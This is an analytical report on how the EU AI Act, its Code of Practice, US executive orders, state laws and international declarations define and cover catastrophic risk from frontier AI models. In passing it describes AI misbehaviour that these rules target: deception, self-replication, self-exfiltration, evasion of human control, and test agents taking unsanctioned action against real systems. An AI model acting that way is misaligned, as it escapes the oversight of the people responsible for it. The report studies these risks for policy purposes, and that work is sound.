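# How major AI governance instruments cover catastrophic risk from frontier models

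## The instruments and what it means to cover a risk

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other developers can build into their own products. US state laws use the term foundation model for much the same thing. Definitions differ on where the frontier begins. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) places it at models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, so the threshold moves as the technology does. California's legislature set a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model (usually counted as floating-point operations, or FLOP). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng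 and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no numerical threshold.

Governments already regulate many products that use AI. The case for separate rules on the underlying model is that dangerous abilities originate there. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model acquires its capabilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them. Inspecting a single application, such as a tutoring service or a coding assistant, will not reveal whether the underlying model could help someone grow a pathogen.

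Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass casualties or of damage on a comparable scale. Some statutes define the term with numbers and conditions, while others never use it.

### Three routes to catastrophe

Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons appear in every US state bill compared in *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The worry is uplift, the help a model gives someone beyond what they could do with other available tools. A model may provide a good deal of uplift if it can work out why a laboratory procedure failed and what to try next, but it provides little by repeating a textbook. California's definition of catastrophic risk reflects this distinction by requiring "expert-level assistance" with a weapon and excluding information already public in substantially similar form.

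Large cyberattacks are the next route. A model can help a human attacker find a weakness and write the code to exploit it, or it can carry out the attack largely by itself. The California definition counts a cyberattack only where the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so that part of the definition excludes attacks that a person directs with a model's help.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Unlike weapons misuse, it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. It also appeared later in American legislation. CSIS finds it first in California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, then in the Illinois and Massachusetts bills and the amended New York law. These risks can overlap, since a model that escaped its developer's control might cause harm through a cyberattack.

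The evidence for these concerns became more concrete in 2026, though it is still evidence about what models can do and how they behave in tests. Schwab and colleagues, citing the *International AI Safety Report 2026* among other sources, write that the risks general-purpose models now carry include meaningful uplift toward CBRN weapons, offensive cyber capability, and behavior that resists correction or shutdown. They also report that in July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and two frontier developers each published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability testing. The institute recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. In April, Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems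 without human direction. According to CSIS, that episode led a deregulatory White House to briefly consider a government review of the most capable models before release. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh rate real-world exposure to catastrophic risk as limited, and regard the conditions that would set off a catastrophe as poorly understood. They still want dangerous-capability tests before deployment where the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse, which fairly explains why legislators have acted before any catastrophe has occurred.

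### The instruments and their status

The earliest texts appeared within days of each other in the autumn of 2023. The Group of Seven (G7) governments issued a code of conduct through their Hiroshima Process, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The Seoul summit and the EU AI Act followed in 2024. That year California's legislature also passed SB 1047, a bill much stricter than the existing American statutes, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

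| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Legal force | Status at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process code of conduct | G7 governments | 30 October 2023 | Voluntary code for developers | Available to follow; not binding |
| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | 30 October 2023 | Executive order | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | 1–2 November 2023 | Political declaration | Standing; New Zealand joined in October 2024 |
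| Seoul Declaration and Ministerial Statement | Governments at the AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | Political declarations | Standing; not binding |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | 20 AI companies | May 2024 | Company pledge | Standing; not binding |
| AI Act | European Union | June 2024 | Statute (EU regulation) | Duties for general-purpose models apply since 2 August 2025 |
| Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models | European Union, with expert working groups | July 2025 | Voluntary code that helps show compliance with the AI Act | In use |
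| SB 53 | California | Signed 29 September 2025 | State statute | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | New York | Signed December 2025, amended 2026 | State statute | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Signed July 2026 | State statute | Takes effect 1 January 2027; outside audits from 1 January 2028 |

Secondary accounts disagree on some of these dates. The start date for SB 53 comes from Goodwin's law firm alert *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). CSIS gives January 2027, probably by mistake, as that is when state agencies owe their first annual reports under the law. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act has two signing dates because Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that the legislature would rewrite it. She signed the replacement text on 27 March 2026, according to AlgeriaTech's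 *What the RAISE Act Does*, which relies on a law firm's client alert. For Illinois, a fact sheet by the technology vendor Carahsoft gives 6 July as the date Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives 7 July, but the one-day difference is unimportant here. More importantly, California's was the only one of the three state laws in effect at the start of December 2026.

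The three are also closely related. New York's rewrite brought the RAISE Act into line with the California law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, and Latham & Watkins describe the Illinois act as modeled substantially on the other two. The acts' nearly identical definitions are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than if the three legislatures had reached them separately. The same caution applies to the likeness between American and European texts, which CSIS attributes more to overlapping people than to one government copying another. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist, campaigned for SB 1047 and then chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation for the EU's Code of Practice. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote the report that Newsom commissioned after his veto and was vice-chair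 of another of the Code's working groups. Largely the same few companies lobbied on all the drafts.

There is no federal statute. The closest thing to one is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. One of its two sponsors was still reworking it as the year ended, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### Degrees of legal force

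A statute binds those it applies to whether or not they agree to it. The EU AI Act is a regulation, a type of EU law that applies directly in every member state without needing national legislation. New York's attorney general will be able to sue a large developer that fails to publish a required document or report an incident. How much a statute achieves still depends on what it requires and of whom.

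An executive order is an instruction from the US president to the executive branch. It binds federal agencies, but it reaches private companies only where an existing statute gives the president or an agency power over them. Executive Order 14110 required developers of models above a compute threshold to report to the federal government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which the president can demand information from industry for national defense. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but the Illinois law uses the same threshold, as McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes. His own Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, is an example of an order that binds agencies. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but does not itself repeal any of them. Broadband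 Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists it among several federal attempts to override state law, none of which is a statute. A further order, in June 2026, set up a framework under which companies can voluntarily give the government access to models before release.

The EU's Code of Practice is harder to classify because it is voluntary but tied to a binding law. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. CSIS observes that the Act states these duties broadly, without detail on how to comply. The Code supplies that detail. Signing and following it gives a company a recognized way to show that it meets the Act's requirements, but a company that refuses still has all four duties and must show compliance some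 other way.

California law can give legal force to a document that has none of its own. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal standard on incident reporting, even a guidance document, as a substitute for the state's own rules. Once a developer declares that it will follow that standard, failing to meet it violates California law. The Illinois version also covers risk mitigation and independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

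A political declaration records what governments jointly believe and intend. In the Bletchley Declaration, the signatories "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage", and they leave each country to classify risks according to its own circumstances and legal framework. A government that ignored the text would face diplomatic consequences at most, and the text places no obligations on developers. Its value is that it records a shared description of the problem, with both China and the United States among the signatories.

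A company pledge binds only the company that makes it, and only to the extent that the company wants to protect its reputation. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit are pledges of this kind. CSIS ranks them among the lightest of the nine frameworks it compares and suspects that negotiation with the companies in the weeks before the summit shaped them.

Pledges can become law, however, and this has been the main American development since 2025. Several large developers had already published safety frameworks, which are written policies on how they assess severe risks and what safeguards they apply. The California legislature acknowledged this in its findings for SB 53, available in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), but said that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. The act therefore requires each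 large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with such a framework. The developer still chooses most of the content, but departing from its own published policy now breaks the law.

Schwab and colleagues coded the provisions relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent were in binding law. Apart from the EU, none of the twenty legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The sample excludes the United States and China by design, so the 22 percent figure describes governments that receive frontier models. Counting the texts that mention a risk there would greatly overstate how much anyone has to do about it.

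### Explicit, implicit and absent coverage

An instrument covers a risk explicitly if its text names the risk, and implicitly if it uses broader terms that would include the risk. Otherwise, coverage is absent. This test applies to each risk separately, so an instrument may explicitly cover biological weapons but not cover loss of control at all.

The EU regime has examples of all three. The Safety and Security chapter of the Code of Practice explicitly covers CBRN weapons, cyber offense and loss of control. The list of serious incidents that providers must report includes the death of a person and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, so it implicitly covers an engineered epidemic or an attack on a power grid, though it names neither. The requirement that every provider of a general-purpose model keep a copyright policy has no bearing on mass casualties.

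Broad wording can cover a risk implicitly, but a regulator has to decide that the wording extends to that risk, and a developer with a lot at stake may dispute the decision. Naming the risk explicitly avoids this dispute, but a fixed list may omit risks that emerge later.

It also matters where in the document a risk is named. Operative text creates duties or commitments. Recitals, the numbered paragraphs that open an EU law, create no duties, but a court or regulator may use them to interpret the articles. Legislative findings serve a similar purpose in an American statute. The AI Act's articles define systemic risk, its category for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, in general terms, while a recital names weapons, offensive cyber capability and problems of control.

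An introduction can be misleading about which risks a law covers. California and New York define catastrophic risk almost word for word the same way in their operative provisions, and both definitions name CBRN weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and a model's evasion of control. Their introductions differ, however. The California legislature's findings list "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control", while the matching paragraph in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* refers only to "capabilities that pose catastrophic risks". A reader who compared only the introductions would wrongly conclude that New York had retreated from the specifics. It is more troubling when an introduction describes a risk vividly but the duties never address it, because the law then appears to offer protection that it doesn't.

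Declarations have no such formal division, but a looser version of the distinction still applies. The Bletchley signatories acknowledge the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" in a passage describing the problem. In a later paragraph, they undertake to cooperate on the risks "most likely found in relation to frontier AI", a phrase that includes catastrophic risks but doesn't mention them explicitly.

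### Six questions for comparing the texts

Two instruments can both name a risk explicitly and differ in almost every other way. Six questions show the differences: whether the instrument names the risk, how severe the harm must be, which models it covers, what it requires, who checks compliance, and what follows a breach. The Bletchley Declaration and the amended New York law are useful to compare because both name the risk.

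The declaration uses the word "catastrophic" but gives no measure of severity. The New York definition requires a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars in property damage, in a single incident. Developers can assess risks against these thresholds, but the definition excludes any harm below them, including a series of smaller harms in separate incidents.

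The Bletchley Declaration covers whichever models are most advanced at the time. New York's law covers foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. An explicit law can therefore cover less than it seems to. New York's law clearly names chemical weapons, but it would not apply if a model below the compute threshold helped someone release a nerve agent. California's drafters acknowledged this problem in their findings, which state that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk and that further legislation may then be needed.

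The declaration encourages developers to be transparent about their plans to measure and mitigate harmful capabilities. New York requires a large developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a model. Each developer sets its own thresholds for when a capability becomes dangerous, so the same law may require much more of one company than of another.

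Nobody checks anything under the declaration. In New York, an office within the Department of Financial Services will receive incident reports and summaries of risk assessments, but developers will carry out the assessments themselves. They need not involve outside evaluators, but must disclose the extent of any involvement. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begins its definition of catastrophic risk with the same words as New York's, but it will also require large developers to hire independent auditors from 2028. Comparing only the risks each law names would miss this difference.

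Breaching the declaration has no legal consequence, whereas a large developer that breaches the New York law faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later violation. Only the attorney general can bring the action. The penalties apply if a developer fails to publish or report required information, is dishonest, or does not follow its own framework. A developer that met all these duties could still release a model that contributed to a catastrophe, and the law would not penalize it for the catastrophe.

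## How binding rules name catastrophic risk

Binding rules name catastrophic risks in different places, and the effect of naming them depends on the place. The EU AI Act names them in a recital rather than in its definition of systemic risk, and the Code of Practice then made it compulsory to assess some of them. Executive Order 14110 used them to define the models it covered. California, New York and Illinois wrote them into the definition of the risk that developers must manage.

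### Systemic risk in the AI Act

The AI Act's special duties for the most capable models all depend on the term "systemic risk", defined in Article 3(65). Under the definition, set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, the risk must be specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the companies that build products on a model. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.

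The article implicitly covers an engineered epidemic, which would harm public health, along with a great deal else. Reach alone can produce the market impact, so a widely used model could pose a systemic risk without endangering anyone's life. The European Commission describes systemic risks more simply in a question-and-answer page, as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models.

The words "specific to" narrow the definition. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Suppose a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent, but a dozen older models can too. The wording would let the new model's developer argue that the danger, however grave, is not specific to the frontier. It would also let the Commission reply that the older models match the frontier in this one respect.

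Recital 110 supplies the missing names. In the European Commission's *Recital 110*, the text begins with broad outcomes, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, and harm to democratic processes. It then turns to dangers that "international approaches have so far identified", a phrase that points to texts such as the G7's Hiroshima code. These include:

- intentional misuse, and unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent
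- CBRN risks, such as lower barriers to developing, acquiring or using weapons
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities
- the capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure
- models that copy themselves or train other models

The same sentence then lists bias and discrimination, disinformation, and threats to privacy, without ranking them below the weapons. The last risk it lists is a chain reaction that could affect an entire city.

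Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". If a provider claims that these words don't cover biological weapons, the recital helps the Commission show that they do.

### The Code's four specified risks

Measure 2.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the Code of Practice, requires signatories to identify systemic risks in two ways. First, they must compile possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, examine the nature and sources of those risks, and decide which are systemic for their model. They must draw on examples ranging from major accidents to discrimination, privacy and concentration of power. Second, they must assess a fixed list of four risks, regardless of which others they identify.

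The CBRN entry covers both attacks and accidents. A model may add to the risk by significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors or by significantly increasing the harm they could do. Coaching a novice increases the number of possible attackers, while helping a trained virologist make a pathogen more transmissible raises the possible death toll. The entry for cyber offense, another of the four, includes the same two ways of adding to risk and concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.

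The Code defines loss of control in the usual way and lists many possible origins, including misalignment with human values, deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in the model's goals, and autonomously creating or improving AI systems. The remaining risk, harmful manipulation, is the strategic distortion of beliefs or behavior in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers. The Code ties this risk to democratic processes and fundamental rights and does not mention deaths, so even its short list of risks extends beyond mass-casualty harm.

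Being on the list also affects how a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each of the four listed risks, Measure 4.1 requires measurable risk tiers defined by what the model can do. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. A signatory must therefore describe, for example, a more dangerous level of biological capability than its model has, and explain how it will use the tiers to judge the risk. For other systemic risks, it may choose different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

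The Code gives some of the recital's entries more force than others. It makes CBRN weapons, cyber offense and control problems specified risks. It treats self-replication as a possible source of loss of control, and disinformation overlaps with manipulation. The Code also lists characteristics that help a company recognize a systemic risk. One corresponds to the recital's chain reaction, and others include speed, irreversibility and the power of a few people to cause disproportionate harm. Discrimination appears only among the examples for the open search, so a signatory must consider it but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk for its model.

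### Providers that have not signed

Meta said in July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. A provider that does not sign does not have to assess the four risks as a fixed set, because that requirement comes from the Code. It is still bound by Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act and must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

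Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on these duties, a provider that has not signed the Code should report its measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, and explain how they achieve compliance. The guidelines suggest a gap analysis that compares the provider's measures with those in the Code. A company that left out biological weapons would find it hard to hide the omission in such an analysis and would need to give a reason for it. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

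The European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that they are not legally binding, though they will guide enforcement. In them, the AI Office interprets the duty to report serious incidents, which applies to signatories and non-signatories alike, as covering serious cybersecurity breaches. These include one control problem, a model's "self-exfiltration", in which it copies its own parameters out of secure storage.

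The Commission's guidelines call the Code a straightforward way of demonstrating compliance with the Act, but the Code's own objectives, reproduced in Zacherl's unofficial edition, *Code of Practice* (2025), state that adherence is not conclusive evidence. A signatory could therefore assess all four risks and still fall short of Article 55. The guidelines reserve the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies, for companies that follow harmonized standards, a separate set of technical standards under EU law. CSET describes signatories as benefiting from this presumption, which overstates the legal protection they get from signing.

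### Section 3(k) of Executive Order 14110

President Biden's executive order named similar dangers in October 2023, months before the EU adopted the AI Act, but used them to define a "dual-use foundation model" in Section 3(k) (Federal Register, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). To meet the technical part of the definition, a model had to be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (without human labels for each example), contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and be useful in a wide range of contexts.

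The rest of the definition concerned danger. The model had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it would, on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The section gave three examples:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire or use CBRN weapons
- enabling powerful offensive cyber operations by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets
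- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

The words "such as by" introduced these examples, so the list was not exhaustive. A model that posed a comparable threat to public health in another way could still meet the definition.

Under Section 3(k), a model also met the definition even if its developer had added technical protections to stop users from exploiting its dangerous abilities. Together with the words about easy modification, this focused the definition on what a model could do without its safeguards. That was sensible for a definition meant to identify models worth watching, since users can sometimes bypass safeguards and anyone who obtains a model's parameters may be able to remove them.

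A model can meet the technical test without meeting the danger test. In a report on models with public parameters, the NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications policy, used "foundation model" as shorthand for the order's term. It noted that other writers use "foundation model" without requiring tens of billions of parameters, and that not all foundation models display dual-use capabilities.

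The dangers named in Section 3(k) had less legal effect than their prominence suggested, because the section imposed no duty by itself. The order's reporting requirements used a compute threshold until the Commerce Department could set its own technical conditions. A developer could therefore have to report a model to the government even if no one had established that it could help build a weapon.

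The definition lapsed when Trump revoked the order. His voluntary framework of June 2026, Executive Order 14409, again treats advanced models as potential dual-use tools and creates a category of "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The framework does not require licensing, so no binding federal definition has replaced the one in section 3(k).

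### The three state laws

California's SB 53 names its hazards as things a model might do. Section 22757.11 of the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of deaths, injuries or property damage above set figures, arising from a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must do at least one of the following:

- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
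- act without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is either a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

The category of autonomous conduct covers more than hacking. It could include an AI agent stealing from millions of bank accounts or killing people through machinery it controlled. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, written for the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy organization, summarizes the category as conduct that would be a crime if a human committed it, but the statute lists only four crimes, and arson is not one of them. Murder and theft also require a certain state of mind, and the definition contains no guidance on how to apply that element to software.

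The definition excludes some sources of risk, most importantly information that is already public in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer need not treat a model's summary of a chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk, but it cannot claim the exclusion because a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer. The exclusion is harder to apply when every fact is public but nobody has assembled them. If a model combines fifty papers into a working protocol and corrects the errors, a developer might argue that the information was already public. The better reading is that no source offered it in substantially similar form, although the statute does not settle the point.

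The definition also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government, and it excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The software exclusion adds little, because the main definition already requires the developer's activities to contribute materially to the harm. It may still reassure a developer whose model was a minor part of a system that failed.

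Gluck's comparison shows that New York's final text has the same routes and exclusions. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan note in *The new frontier* that the two states had differed markedly on definitions, obligations and penalties before New York's legislature took up the amendment in January 2026. The version New York passed in 2025 named weapons and autonomous criminal conduct but not evasion of control. It would also have required that the harm be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and that those activities be a "substantial factor" in it. The final act adds evasion of control and drops both phrases, which makes it easier to connect a developer's conduct with a disaster.

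The Illinois act, SB 315, uses nearly the same definition, so the three states differ little in which catastrophes they name.

California and New York differ in how their laws can be updated, which could affect the hazards those laws cover over time. New York's regulators can make rules to implement the RAISE Act, so they may be able to clarify what counts as expert-level assistance or evasion of control. In California, the Department of Technology may recommend changes to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. Gluck's summary of the department's review does not mention the definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves the legislature to notice if the list of hazards has become outdated.

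### Similar names, different tests

The instruments look more alike in a list of headings than they do in their wording.

| Hazard | AI Act, Recital 110 | Code of Practice | Executive Order 14110, section 3(k) | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Lower barriers to entry | Lower barriers or greater impact, including accidents | Lower barriers for non-experts | Expert-level assistance with creating or releasing a weapon |
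| Cyberattack | Help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Automated discovery and exploitation across many targets | Attack by a model without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | Unintended control problems and self-replication | Inability to direct, modify or shut down a model | Evasion through deception or obfuscation | Evasion of the developer's or user's control |
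| Manipulation | Disinformation | Always assessed | Not named | Not named |
| Discrimination | Named | Considered in the open search | Not named | Not named |
| Autonomous violent or property crime | Not named | Not named | Not named | Murder, assault, extortion and theft |

The gap is widest for cyberattacks, the most familiar form of AI misuse, where the states' wording is the narrowest of the group. Suppose a criminal group uses a frontier model to find flaws in hospital software and help write an attack that shuts down emergency care across a country. The Code names this risk, as did section 3(k), but the attack would not count as an autonomous cyberattack under the state definitions because people directed it.

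The state definitions' test for weapons depends on the quality of the assistance, not on who receives it, so it can cover help to a trained scientist, which the example in section 3(k) left out. The test is narrower in another respect, because it refers only to creating or releasing a weapon. The order and the Code also mention acquisition, which would more clearly include advice on how to steal a radioactive source.

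The state lists also cover only the kinds of risk they name. A model could help run a power grid under proper human supervision, make an error, and cause a blackout that kills hundreds of people. The incident would fit none of the state categories, whatever the death toll, because it involves no weapon, no attack by the model, and no loss of control. The AI Act could cover this risk, since its definition is general and its recital begins with major accidents and the disruption of critical sectors.

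### The dispute over a fixed list

Accidents of this kind were central to an early objection to the Code. The first draft, in late 2024, listed six systemic risks: the four that were later kept, plus large-scale discrimination and the use of AI to automate research. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, argued that the list favored remote dangers over likely ones. In *EU AI Act* (2024), which draws on comments Jernite wrote with Bruna Trevelin, Hugging Face asked the drafters to reconsider the list.

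Jernite's main concern was unintended harm from the careless use of general-purpose models as they become part of ordinary digital infrastructure. He pointed to the CrowdStrike failure of 2024, in which a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world, and suggested that AI-generated code could cause outages on that scale. He also suggested that flawed AI summaries could cause people to lose their unemployment benefits. He thought there was better evidence for these harms than for the draft's categories, and that they were easier to reduce through good documentation and testing in context. He called CBRN risk remote and loss of control speculative, with no clear definition or threat model. He thought manipulation depends too heavily on context to measure in a model alone.

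Jernite also argued that the list came about because several large developers had already organized their safety frameworks around the same topics, which made those topics the easiest for the drafters to agree on. In his view, smaller companies would then have to comply with requirements that had no shared scientific methods behind them, and people worried about other harms would struggle to be heard. He proposed grouping risks by how they arise, such as through inappropriate deployment in critical settings or the scaling up of abuse, and giving independent researchers a larger part in defining them.

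Some of Jernite's criticism is now outdated. The evidence on weapons uplift and on models that resist control is much stronger than it was in December 2024, and the final Code at least defines loss of control. But the argument about likelihood is still reasonable, because test results do not show how often disasters will follow, whereas software outages and wrongly denied benefits are familiar events.

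Jernite's examples fit the AI Act's definition less well. Systemic risks must be specific to frontier capabilities, and a weaker model can write faulty code at least as easily as a strong one. Jernite anticipated this objection and argued that such harms do arise from high-impact capabilities, because companies market their systems as able to write secure code for critical uses. The recital's opening words about accidents support his reading, but the phrase "specific to" in the article favors a narrower list of risks.

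In the statement they published with the safety chapter, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted it said the core of the definition is that a risk must be specific to the frontier. They asked the Commission to say clearly that the duties apply only to such risks. They did not defend the four risks individually. They had assumed that the chapter would apply to only about five to fifteen providers, which weakens the complaint about small developers. But they warned in the same statement that the Act's compute threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years.

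The chapter gives two further grounds for the list: the international approaches mentioned in Recital 110 and the precautionary principle, which it describes as particularly important where scientific data do not yet permit a complete assessment of a risk. The drafters' main disagreement with Jernite is over this principle. He wanted evidence to determine which risks deserved priority, while they were willing to require an assessment because the evidence was incomplete. The drafters have the stronger case for irreversible harms that could kill thousands, because conclusive evidence might come only from the disaster itself.

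CSET's analysis adds a practical reason for a fixed list, although it does not address Jernite directly. It cites a finding that fewer than half of the companies in one review reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism. Many large developers were evidently not testing for these risks, even if Jernite is right that they were content to talk about them. With only an open search for risks, a company could avoid testing for an inconvenient one by deciding that it was not systemic.

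Jernite had argued that automated research was not in itself a risk, and the final Code dropped it as a separate entry. It also dropped discrimination, which he had regarded, along with cyber offense, as one of the better-grounded categories. Accidents and critical infrastructure remain among the examples for the open search. Neither Jernite nor CSET gives figures on how companies divide their testing effort, so the claim that a fixed list draws resources away from other harms is plausible but unproven. Much depends on whether the AI Office examines the open search as closely as the four specified risks. If it accepts a perfunctory search whenever the work on weapons looks thorough, companies will have little reason to spend money on anything else.

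## How declarations and voluntary codes name catastrophic risk

Recital 110 of the AI Act credits "international approaches" with identifying the dangers it lists. These were voluntary texts that governments and companies produced between July and November 2023. The recital takes most of its list from the G7's Hiroshima code, which took much of it from a pledge by seven American companies. Later declarations kept far less of the list.

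### The White House commitments of July 2023

The seven companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023). The first commitment in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) concerns red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. The companies promised to give significant attention to five subjects: biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as the ways a system can lower the barriers to making or using weapons; cyber capabilities; the effects of connecting models to tools and other systems, including the capacity to control physical systems; models that copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias.

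The commitments do not mention nuclear weapons or give a reason for omitting them. They also do not mention loss of control as a general idea, although a model that copied itself without permission would be an example of it. The only indication of how much harm the companies had in mind is a reference to "significant national security threats".

The pledge applied only to models more powerful overall than those then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so it initially covered no model that the public could use. Its detailed testing regime covered major public releases but not dangerous models that a company kept for its own use.

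The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. In the same document, the administration promised to work with allies on an international code of conduct.

### The G7 code and Recital 110

That code appeared three months later. The leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed it in a joint statement and promised to keep it under review. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out eleven actions for developers to take, the first of which is to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. This action includes a list of seven risks to which organizations "commit to devote attention" when they design their tests. The table shows all seven beside the earlier company pledge and the later recital.

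| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Biological, chemical and radiological | Adds nuclear, and mentions non-state actors | Keeps nuclear, omits non-state actors |
| Cyber capabilities | Help with finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, with a note on defensive uses | Same examples and note, but calls the capabilities offensive | Same examples, no note on defensive uses |
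| Tools and physical systems | Capacity to control physical systems | Adds interference with critical infrastructure | Same as the G7 code |
| Self-replication | Models that copy themselves | Adds models that train other models | Same as the G7 code |
| Bias and discrimination | Named | Named, along with breaches of privacy and other law | Named |
| Disinformation and threats to democratic values | Not in the list | Named | Named |
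| Chain reaction affecting up to an entire city | Not in the list | Named | Named |
| Misuse and problems of control in general | Not in the list | Not in the list | Named |

The G7 list begins with the five White House subjects, in their original order. Both texts discuss cyber capabilities "bearing in mind that such capabilities could also have useful defensive applications", and both describe a program for detecting insider threats in almost identical words. Inflection's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* presents the code as building on the White House commitments and extending them beyond the United States.

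A punctuation mistake connects the G7 code to the AI Act. The White House text refers to "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 version omits the comma after "design", producing the meaningless phrase "design acquisition", and the same phrase appears in the European Commission's copy of the AI Act recital. Two writers are unlikely to make the same slip independently. The G7 code also refers to barriers to entry "including for non-state actors, for weapons development", while the recital has only "including for weapons development", as if someone had cut the phrase about non-state actors and forgotten to remove "including".

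EU negotiators may have worked from a draft of the G7 code instead of the published version, but either way one list passed through all three texts. The recital's opening item came from the Bletchley Declaration. It repeats the declaration's reference to "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" word for word, which brought loss of control into the text of the AI Act.

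Three texts that name the same hazards therefore reflect a single judgment that was edited twice. Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* describes the G7's wider framework as a promising signal of international alignment. The governments' agreement on the wording was a political achievement, but it is weak evidence that each of them had examined the dangers separately.

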